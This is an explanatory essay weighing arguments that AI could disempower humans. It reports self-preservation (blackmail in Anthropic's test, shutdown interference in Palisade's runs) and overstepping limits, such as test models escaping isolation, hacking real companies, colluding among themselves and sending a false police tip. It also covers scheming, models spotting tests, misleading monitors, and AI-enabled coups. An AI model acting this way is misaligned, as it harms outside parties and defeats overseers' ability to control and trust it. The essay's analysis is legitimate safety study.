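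However, the researchers acknowledged that they had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, and said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The information about the affair was also conspicuous. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might produce blackmail because in such stories a detail like that usually gets used.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But it also means that if a model has recognised a test, its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

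In a simpler test in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. In later versions of the test, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite being told not to.

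The models may have interfered with the shutdown because they wanted to survive, or because they had learned to finish what users asked for and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the original experiment and found that the models stopped interfering once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. They concluded that confusion about priorities explained the behavior better than self-preservation did.

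That is reassuring about the models' motives, but a little less so about instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot doesn't want to survive for its own sake either. It resists shutdown because it can't complete its task if it is switched off. The later experiment shows that clear instructions could prevent such resistance in the models tested. Those instructions would also need to work when tasks were longer and models had stronger reasons to ignore them.

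Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in 2025. They compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when some researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into what the animals did. They asked for proper control conditions, clearer theories and more caution about words such as "scheming". Anthropic's study did include control conditions, but the criticism applies to how people often retell the study.

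In 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues built more realistic settings in which an agent could benefit from preserving itself, acquiring resources or protecting its goals. They varied the agent's instructions and its circumstances. The agents schemed very rarely, even when they had a lot to gain, and the researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had recognised the tests. Instructions written to make an agent more determined could produce high rates of scheming, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

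The behaviour was also sensitive to small changes. In one case, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. More oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25 percentage points. A settled desire for power should not depend so heavily on such details, so these results fit the view that current models pick up the behaviour from their instructions and surroundings. This sensitivity also makes the behaviour hard to predict, since a company could change one tool and get a very different agent.

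Developers have reduced the behaviour in the best-known scenarios. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never misbehaved in tests like the one with the executive. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

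This evidence supports the claim that AI systems sometimes protect themselves or their goals as a means to something else. The strongest claim Thorstad discusses, that they would go on to disempower humanity, has no comparable support. Blackmailing an executive to keep a job is serious misconduct, but a person who did it would still be far from wanting to rule the world.

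## What connections and physical means would an AI need?

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the models could threaten the executive only because the researchers had let them send email. To threaten human dominance, an AI would therefore need access as well as goals. Access means the networks, accounts, money, machines and people through which a system can affect the world.

Researchers disagree about how much access would be enough. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, argues that a misaligned superintelligence would need no robotic body, "merely an internet connection". Online, it might outsmart financial markets, invent things faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. Sceptics answer that the internet depends on cables, power stations and repair crews, and that a machine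 that needs all of these could not rule.

### What a connection would supply

An AI system's power would depend on what it could reach through an internet connection. The connection alone gives nobody much power, since billions of people have one and few of them have much influence.

Information is probably the least powerful thing an AI could have access to, because reading a record does not let it change the record. But an AI that makes plans would need information to find out whether a plan was working and whether people had noticed it.

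Communication would let an AI ask, bargain and persuade. Powerful people also rely on this, as when a prime minister spends most of the day talking, reading and signing things while others do the physical work. But it works only while people are willing to listen. Money can get help without persuasion, since a printer will print leaflets for almost anyone who pays. An AI has no legal right to own anything, so it would have to spend from a person's or company's account, which the owner could close.

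An AI needs computing power to run, and more computing power lets more copies run. Robots, vehicles and factory equipment would let it move physical objects without human help.

A system could exchange some of these for others, for example by using money to rent computing power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that access changes over time, because owners often widen a system's role after they start using it. A check on the first day is therefore poor evidence of what the system can reach a year later. They also distinguish what a system has permission to do from what it can do. For example, a cleaner who has permission to enter only one office may carry a master key that opens all of them.

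### A machine behind one screen

Suppose a government keeps a superintelligent system in a sealed room. The system has no network connection, robots or money. One official types questions, reads the answers on a screen and takes them out of the room on paper. If such a system is dangerous because of what it can access, this one should be about as safe as possible.

An AI that could only answer questions would still have influence, because people would act on its answers. If a finance minister follows its advice on taxes for ten years, the AI has largely set the taxes. The minister can reject any piece of advice, but this protects her only if she can tell good advice from bad. She could ask a mathematician to check a proof, but nobody could check in advance whether one trade agreement would make a war less likely than another. The AI could also influence her without saying anything false,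 by describing only three of ten possible policies.

It might also persuade the official to connect it to something. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested a version of this in 2002 by playing the machine himself. In each game, he talked by text for at least two hours with a volunteer who had agreed to keep the machine confined, and tried to persuade the volunteer to release it. He says he won three of his five games. This is weak evidence, because he played so few games, the danger was imaginary and he has never published the conversations. But he had only ordinary human speed and memory, and some of his opponents had been sure that no argument could move them.

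The owners may connect the machine without any persuasion, because doing so is useful. For example, a hospital might give its diagnostic system only a single screen, where nurses have to type in each patient's results. Typing takes hours and introduces mistakes, so the hospital lets the system read the records directly. Doctors then spend their mornings ordering the tests it recommends, so the hospital lets it order routine tests. Each change saves time and perhaps lives, and a hospital that refused would have longer queues than its neighbours. Gwern Branwen expected this same pressure to favour agents over tools.

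### How connected AI systems already are

Almost all AI systems can be reached from many devices. More than a billion people use AI, and in a Gallup survey covering the third quarter of 2026, 16% of US employees said they used it at work every day. Most of this use still consists of asking questions and reading answers, but personal agents can do much more than answer questions.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported the same day that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects, and can start these tasks without being asked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a rival agent, in a month and a half. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Utah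 lets one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

This access is wide but divided among many users. If ten million agents could each spend $50 without asking, together they could spend half a billion dollars. But the money would come from ten million people's accounts at many different banks, and any of those people could disconnect their agent in a minute. Agents could also do damage without working together if they all made the same mistake at once. For example, a faulty update might lead a million of them to cancel the wrong subscription on the same morning.

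### What happened when the tests leaked

Developers still try to isolate models for some tests, especially tests of hacking ability. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models being tested had reached real systems outside the tests and, in some cases, done damage there.

In several cases people had left the connection open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes those involving Anthropic to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Google's model entered the systems of three companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the testing firm had invented a company whose name matched a real internet address, and some of the test computers had unintended internet access.

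In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the models were isolated but got around the isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and many of them wrote that they believed this. In July, the company therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In its September explanation, it concluded that it had trusted the models' statements too much. It identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses or misreads evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

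The best evidence came from rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its task. When researchers changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might hurt someone, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that would have meant giving up.

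Other models behaved somewhat better, though perhaps by luck. One of Anthropic's research models stopped once it realised it had entered a real company's system, but in most reruns it kept going. Google said Gemini had also stopped when it recognised real companies, and Google did not count the incident as misalignment. Anthropic's reruns suggest that a single case of a model stopping is weak evidence that it would stop again.

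Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious as these four. A further report in October covered milder behaviour, most of which the company called "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a small model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

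The OpenAI incident is harder to dismiss as one model fixating on its task, because many agents that should have worked separately found ways to communicate and divided the work between them. According to OpenAI, some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. This is probably the closest AI systems have come to the behavior Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, outside experiments designed to provoke it.

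But the agents had begun by trying to pass a test. Nearly all the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it and kept going for days without improving their scores. An agent shrewdly seeking power would presumably have used that access for something more useful to it.

### How much the incidents prove

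The incidents are strong evidence that isolation is hard to maintain. Anthropic believes its own cases would not have happened if the test computers had been offline as intended. That is probably true, but a safeguard that depends on nobody making a mistake will sometimes fail. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including published models that anyone can run, to reach similar abilities soon.

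People were also slow to notice. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations in the cases Anthropic disclosed in July had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, but OpenAI was slower to understand the problem. Its agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and it did not grasp the scale of the problem until after an alert on 19 July. One OpenAI team had seen part of the behaviour in late May, but the managers who later responded did not know what it meant. Software monitors may not solve this. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the real systems as simulated.

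The incidents are much weaker evidence about human dominance. The models used their access to pursue test answers, and they lost that access once people understood what was happening. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and rebuilt the affected systems. In the tests, the models were also told to attack something and ran without some safeguards that protect released products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, which is still high for such behaviour but lower than Mythos 5's rate of about 80%.

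A capable system could probably get an internet connection even if its owners didn't intend it to have one, but operating without them would be much harder.

### What keeps a data centre running

An AI system is materially self-sufficient if it can keep itself supplied with chips, power and repairs without human labour. No AI system is close to this, because data centres need constant attention from people and supplies from industries that people run.

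Electricity is the most urgent need. According to a 2025 guide from the University of Georgia, servers need a constant supply, which comes from the local utility, with on-site generators as a backup. Those generators often have fuel for only a few days. Chillers, cooling towers and fans remove heat, sometimes with stored water, and without them the servers would overheat long before the fuel ran out. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects them to need about 1,000 by 2030. It also expects shortages of memory, power equipment and grid connections to limit their growth, so even the existing human workforce is struggling to meet demand.

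Parts also fail often. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of these by moving or restarting the work, and staff had to step in substantially only three times. But software can't replace a burnt-out chip. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. Owners would normally replace them sooner, since servers need upgrading every few years, according to Georgia Tech.

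New chips are the hardest thing to supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Each of those machines has around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, some of which are the only firms in the world that can do their particular job. To make its own chips, an AI would need the factory, its equipment, the firms that make the equipment, and the mines and chemical plants that supply those firms.

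An AI might not need to copy all of this. Most people work on things a machine has no use for, such as meals, clothes and schools, so an economy that served only machines could be far smaller than the human one. Solar panels can run for decades with little care, which would reduce the need for fuel. An AI that could tolerate slower computing might also use older chips, which are easier to make. These savings make self-sufficiency easier to imagine, but people or machines would still have to mine the copper, clean the panels and carry the parts.

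### What robots can do now

Robots are the obvious replacement for human hands. Factories worldwide have more than four million industrial robots, but most of them repeat a fixed set of movements in spaces engineers have arranged for them. A self-sufficient AI system would need robots that could handle unfamiliar problems, such as a leaking pipe they had never seen before.

Robots are improving quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That trial covered only one kind of work. General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid, the best result of any model, though simulated objects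 don't jam, rust or leak exactly as real ones do.

A robot that succeeds at 96% of individual actions can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and the robot has a 96% chance of completing each one. If it cannot correct a mistake, it will complete fewer than 2% of such repairs, since 0.96¹⁰⁰ is about 0.017. If it notices every failure and can retry once, with the same chance of success and no damage done, its success rate for each step rises to 99.84%, and it would complete about 85% of the repairs. The ability to notice and recover from mistakes may therefore matter more than the success rate that companies advertise.

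Driverless cars suggest how long the last part can take. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. They had become better than people at ordinary driving but still failed in a situation most drivers would have understood. Unusual situations make up most of the work of maintaining a power grid after a storm.

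### Mueller's objection, and the hired hand

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks all this undermines the case for an AI takeover. He makes the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). In its summary of an earlier version, the Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, lists three fallacies behind fears of AI, including the belief that a machine with superior powers of calculation would gain unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

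Mueller argues that to escape human control, an AI would need robots or something similar to act for it, a source of power, and the infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre alone could not provide these. Georgia Tech's account of the article adds that physical laws limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. AI also consists of many systems rather than a single being, and these face different constraints. Medical AI has to satisfy drug regulators and doctors, while a company that collects text for training has to deal with copyright law. Mueller also says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

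Many descriptions of superintelligence assume too readily that an AI that knows how to do something would be able to do it. Institutions can block or delay even a very capable AI. The cleverest lawyer in a country cannot make herself a judge, because other people have to appoint her. Similarly, an AI might design a better power station in an afternoon, but planning permission could still take five years.

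The Future of Life Institute replies that a rich and clever machine could pay or manipulate people to act for it unwittingly. Powerful people have always depended on others in this way. Emperors relied on farmers for food, and couriers don't usually ask why a customer wants a parcel moved.

An AI would not have to recruit most of the people it needed. Engineers already keep power stations running and TSMC's staff already make chips because they are paid to, and few of them know or care which AI model their work will support. An AI that left the economy alone could keep benefiting from their work without deceiving any of them, and its dependence on them would restrain it only if they found a reason to stop.

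But the people an AI relied on could stop working for it, as the East India Company's soldiers did in 1857. Banks can freeze accounts, and money is useful only while people run shops that accept it. It is much easier to hide the purpose of one delivery than to hide the purpose of an entire government from the millions of people who work for it. An AI that tried to manipulate the public for years would face opposition from journalists, rivals and police, many of whom would have their own AI systems.

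Mueller is therefore right that intelligence does not bring unlimited control, but an AI would not need unlimited control to threaten human dominance. His remedy also assumes that people notice the problem in time and are willing to act. The OpenAI agents could have been reprogrammed at any time during the two months when nobody in charge understood what they were doing.

### Harming people, resisting removal and ruling

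Much of the disagreement about access comes from treating the abilities to cause harm, resist removal and influence world events as one. A system that can cause harm may still be easy to remove, and even one that nobody can remove may have no influence over world events.

| What the system achieves | What it would need | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Causes harm | One useful connection, or one person who acts on its answers | Models under test have damaged outside companies' systems |
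| Resists removal | Copies that people cannot find, or people who cannot or will not switch it off | Models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, but no developer has reported one that it could not stop |
| Rules with human labour | Lasting influence over most important decisions, and people who keep working | Nothing close to this |
| Manages without people | Chips, power and repairs that need no human labour | Nothing close to this |

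Mueller's objection hardly applies to causing harm, because an AI needs very little to do that. A system in a sealed room could cause harm without having a goal, simply by giving one bad answer about a drug dose.

To remove a system, people have to notice the danger, find every part of the system and shut it all down without causing greater harm. Sienicki and Sienicki think this is often possible, especially when a model runs on known computers. Removal becomes harder when copies run in several countries, or when a hospital network would stop working without the system. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. But leading models need expensive, specialised computers that use a lot of electricity, so they have fewer places to hide than the Morris worm had.

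How long an AI system could resist would depend on its supplies. It could last a few days on generator fuel if people cut off the power, and perhaps some years on existing chips if the power stayed on. It could resist permanently only if it became self-sufficient or enough people kept supplying it. People might do so because they feared it, because it paid them, because they believed in it, or because they had voluntarily handed over so many decisions that they saw no alternative.

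AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against extinction than against the loss of dominance. A machine that killed everyone today would soon stop working, so one that could plan ahead would have a strong reason not to. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well for much the same reason. But a machine could rule people while needing their labour, as the planters of Saint-Domingue ruled the enslaved people whose labour they needed.

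## Could people lose control without any machine intending it?

Humans could lose their dominance even if no machine tried to take it. Suppose a ministry, a bank and a newspaper each hand more work to AI systems every year because the systems do it well. After thirty years, people might make few of the important decisions, even though every system had only done its job.

In the best-known version of the argument, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's labour, taxes, military service and attention. As AI supplies these, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Unlike dependence on farming or electricity, dependence on AI could end human dominance, because AI systems would be making the decisions.

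### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, sue or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have through being needed matters more. Institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep enough of them alive, trained and willing to cooperate. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still has to pay them enough to eat. This influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

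Even states that organised genocide depended on people, which limited how long they could ignore basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues make this point without claiming that institutions are just.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of the country's income for over a century. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. A nurse can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because a hospital pays her to work.

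Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people plenty of other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, employers would have much less reason to hire people, though people might keep some jobs through comparative advantage. Strikes would lose their force, and people without wages could not use their spending to influence what companies make.

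Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They would face the competitive pressure that Gwern Branwen described, and they would save money because AI needs no minimum wage, sick pay or pension. The change could also begin before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies may not spend ten years training as a radiologist. If many students make the same choice, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have another reason to buy the AI.

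People might still get richer. Suppose their total income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. If they began with all the income, they would end with a tenth of it. They would live better but have little influence over what the economy produced, most of which might be computers and power stations for machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford food.

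### The state, and the example of oil

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has reason to grant them rights. Even a dictator needs guards and clerks, who can refuse his orders.

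AI could weaken all of these reasons. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce the need for soldiers and police, and might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI could also draft laws and decide court cases. Politicians would still hold office, but they might ask an AI which laws to pass and what the existing law says.

Oil-funded states give some idea of what might follow. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its money from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families, and it has less need to consult anyone else.

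Suppose a democratic government raises $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Over twenty years, AI companies replace workers as its main source of revenue. The amounts below are invented, and total revenue stays the same to keep the example simple.

| Billions of dollars a year | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes from workers | 80 | 50 | 15 |
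| Taxes from AI companies | 5 | 35 | 70 |
| Other revenue | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Loss if a tenth of workers leave the country | 8 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Loss if the largest AI company leaves, taking half of the AI taxes | 2.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

At the start, a finance minister who neglects schools and hospitals will eventually collect less tax. Ten years later, taxes from one AI company fund more than a sixth of the budget. When the company asks for cheaper electricity and fewer rules, the minister has good reason to agree. Many voters have lost their jobs by then, so the government uses the taxes from AI to pay every citizen a monthly income.

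After twenty years, most citizens live on this payment. Refusing to work no longer gives them leverage over the government, which can now put pressure on them by delaying their money. Universities cost a great deal and add little to revenue, so ministers cut them. Elections still take place, and nobody plotted to bring this about.

This story is weakest where governments can lose elections, because they still need votes, whoever pays the taxes. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael L. Ross found in 2001 that it tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that it generally did not.

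Oil is also an imperfect test, because oil states still need human labour. The Gulf monarchies employ millions of foreign workers, and Norway needs its teachers, nurses and soldiers as much as any other country. Norway's experience therefore suggests that a democracy can survive when its government depends less on taxing its citizens, but not that it could survive if the government hardly needed them.

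### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they could become. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, an idea could survive even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

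A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers trained later models on the text. Users could then get unrelated models to act like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. The character spread partly because models could reproduce it so easily, though it did little harm.

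People might also choose AI culture because they like it. A chatbot can be patient at any hour and write a story for a single reader. Human culture might flourish while still losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

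*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people's values affect how they govern the economy and the state. It says social media algorithms have already shown this by radicalising politics, but the evidence for that is less clear. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Three months later, their political attitudes had not measurably changed, though three months is short compared with a lifetime of using such feeds.

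### Why the three could fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can do harm as well as correct problems. People usually expect the systems to correct each other. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can share out the profits, and if the state ignores the public, a free press and protests can force it to respond. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules and persuading people to welcome automation, which would bring them more profits.

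A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. In the example above, the monthly payment solved an economic problem by making citizens dependent on the government. If people then asked the government to protect them from manipulative AI media, it would also gain power over what they read and watched.

A company or country would find it hard to stop the process alone. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose its customers, and a country that limited AI might fall behind its rivals. The most powerful economies could then be those where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue, but they expect these mostly to buy time. Companies will gain more from getting round a rule the more money it costs them.

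### Would people put up with it?

The people in this account are rather passive. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that would worsen the loss of influence and none that would slow it. People who lose their jobs can organise, strike and start political parties. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use.

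Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union, for example, strongly protects workers, while the Chinese Communist Party closely controls companies. People may also act early. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which only the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology.

The argument for gradual disempowerment has a serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly to say that governments with advanced AI could predict and prevent it. They give much less attention to the years before governments have such systems, when people would have the best chance of changing course.

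Jedlička's examples offer limited reassurance. The textile workers lost after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines continued to spread. The Hollywood writers won because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of bargaining power. Jedlička accepts that the gradual path could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power.

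### Votes, property and the power to reverse decisions

Another objection is that people would still own nearly everything. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if wages disappeared and AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the people who own land, companies and computers. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to citizens. People would also still be the ones paying for culture, so ideas that obviously harmed them would sell badly.

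Davidson adds that people would have time to notice the problem and respond, which they might not have in a sudden takeover. He also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. If the systems really pursued people's goals, they might run a health service much better than ministers do, and people might get more of what they want.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property is less secure than it looks, because it depends on a state to enforce it. Another reader added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, while someone who lives entirely on investments may starve. Ownership also may not bring influence. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it.

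The comparison with kings is weaker than it sounds, as one of Davidson's readers pointed out. English kings lost power through war and invasion, not through a long series of small conveniences. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688 after an invasion that many English nobles supported. The landed aristocracy is a better example, because its members kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution but gradually lost power to factory owners. In both cases, though, the power went to other humans.

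In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that his critics keep relying on one system to repair another. They expect the state to repair the economy, culture to repair the state, and the economy or the state to repair culture, although all three would be losing their need for people at the same time. Davidson asks why the systems, which start in fairly good condition, would not keep each other healthy. Kulveit's reply shows that they could fail together, but whether they would depends on how fast each one weakened and how early people reacted.

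Early action matters because people can gradually lose the ability to reverse a decision. A finance ministry that has let AI write its budgets for twenty years may employ nobody who can write one. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people still vote and approve budgets while AI systems make the real choices. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These dates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not much use as a forecast.

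Davidson's hardest question is how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. If they had honest and very capable AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose everything, and they would be few enough to negotiate. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI systems could act without restriction. Kulveit also doubts that the people at the top of a state or large company really control it, since they often serve the institution more than it serves them.

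Davidson guesses that a future in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He called his notes very rough, so the number deserves little weight. He also tried to build the strongest opposing case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, AI systems have slightly wrong goals but do not seek power. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, even though the systems spend nearly all of what they produce on things no human values. People gradually adopt beliefs that excuse this.

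### How much people have delegated so far

A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey, 16% of US employees said they used AI at work every day, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, about the same share as before.

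These figures describe how many people use AI, which is a poor measure of how much influence they have given up. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people could use AI to write all of their code without losing power in any important sense. A lawyer who asks AI to correct her spelling counts as a user, and so does one who lets it choose her clients. A company that uses AI only to decide whom to hire and promote could still give up a great deal of influence.

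Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also track labour's share of national income. A large and lasting fall in that share would be much better evidence of economic disempowerment than a rise in the number of chatbot users, though it would not show who made the decisions.

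The closest look at actual use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some people asked Claude what to say at every step of a romance and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few of them, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted it.

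Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more favorably than average. That supports part of the argument about culture, because a company that trains its AI to please people may also train it to mislead them. The risky conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among those on which users had sent feedback. The researchers could not tell why. The study measured effects on individuals, who can follow a chatbot's bad romantic advice and still vote, run a company or campaign to ban the chatbot. It also mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself.

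### When a few people use AI to seize power

Davidson worries more about people who would use AI to take power deliberately. The central point of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. But elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

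People who help with a plot can also expose it. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. A plot with 10 people would stay secret about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), compared with less than 1% of the time for a plot with 500. If AI could do the work of 490 of those 500 people, it would remove most of the protection that the risk of exposure provides, unless the AI reported the plot itself.

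Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways one person could use AI to seize power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An engineer could secretly train military AI to follow her orders while it appeared to serve the government. The head of an AI company could use a model available to no one else to plan a coup, break into computers and win over allies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that hacking would be especially useful against an automated army, because an attacker could take control of its weapons as well as disable them.

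Developers could restore part of the old check by training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers have sometimes done. Governments could also require outside experts to look for hidden loyalties in these systems, and could prevent any small group from having sole access to the strongest models. These precautions would have to work against the people with the most power to remove them, including the heads of governments and AI companies.

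A successful coup of this kind, like the world dictatorship discussed earlier, would end nearly everyone's influence but not human dominance. Power could also become this concentrated without a plot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if labour earned a much smaller share of income, most of the rest would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it. Other people could then gain little influence through hard work. Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a few than of how everyone could lose it to machines.

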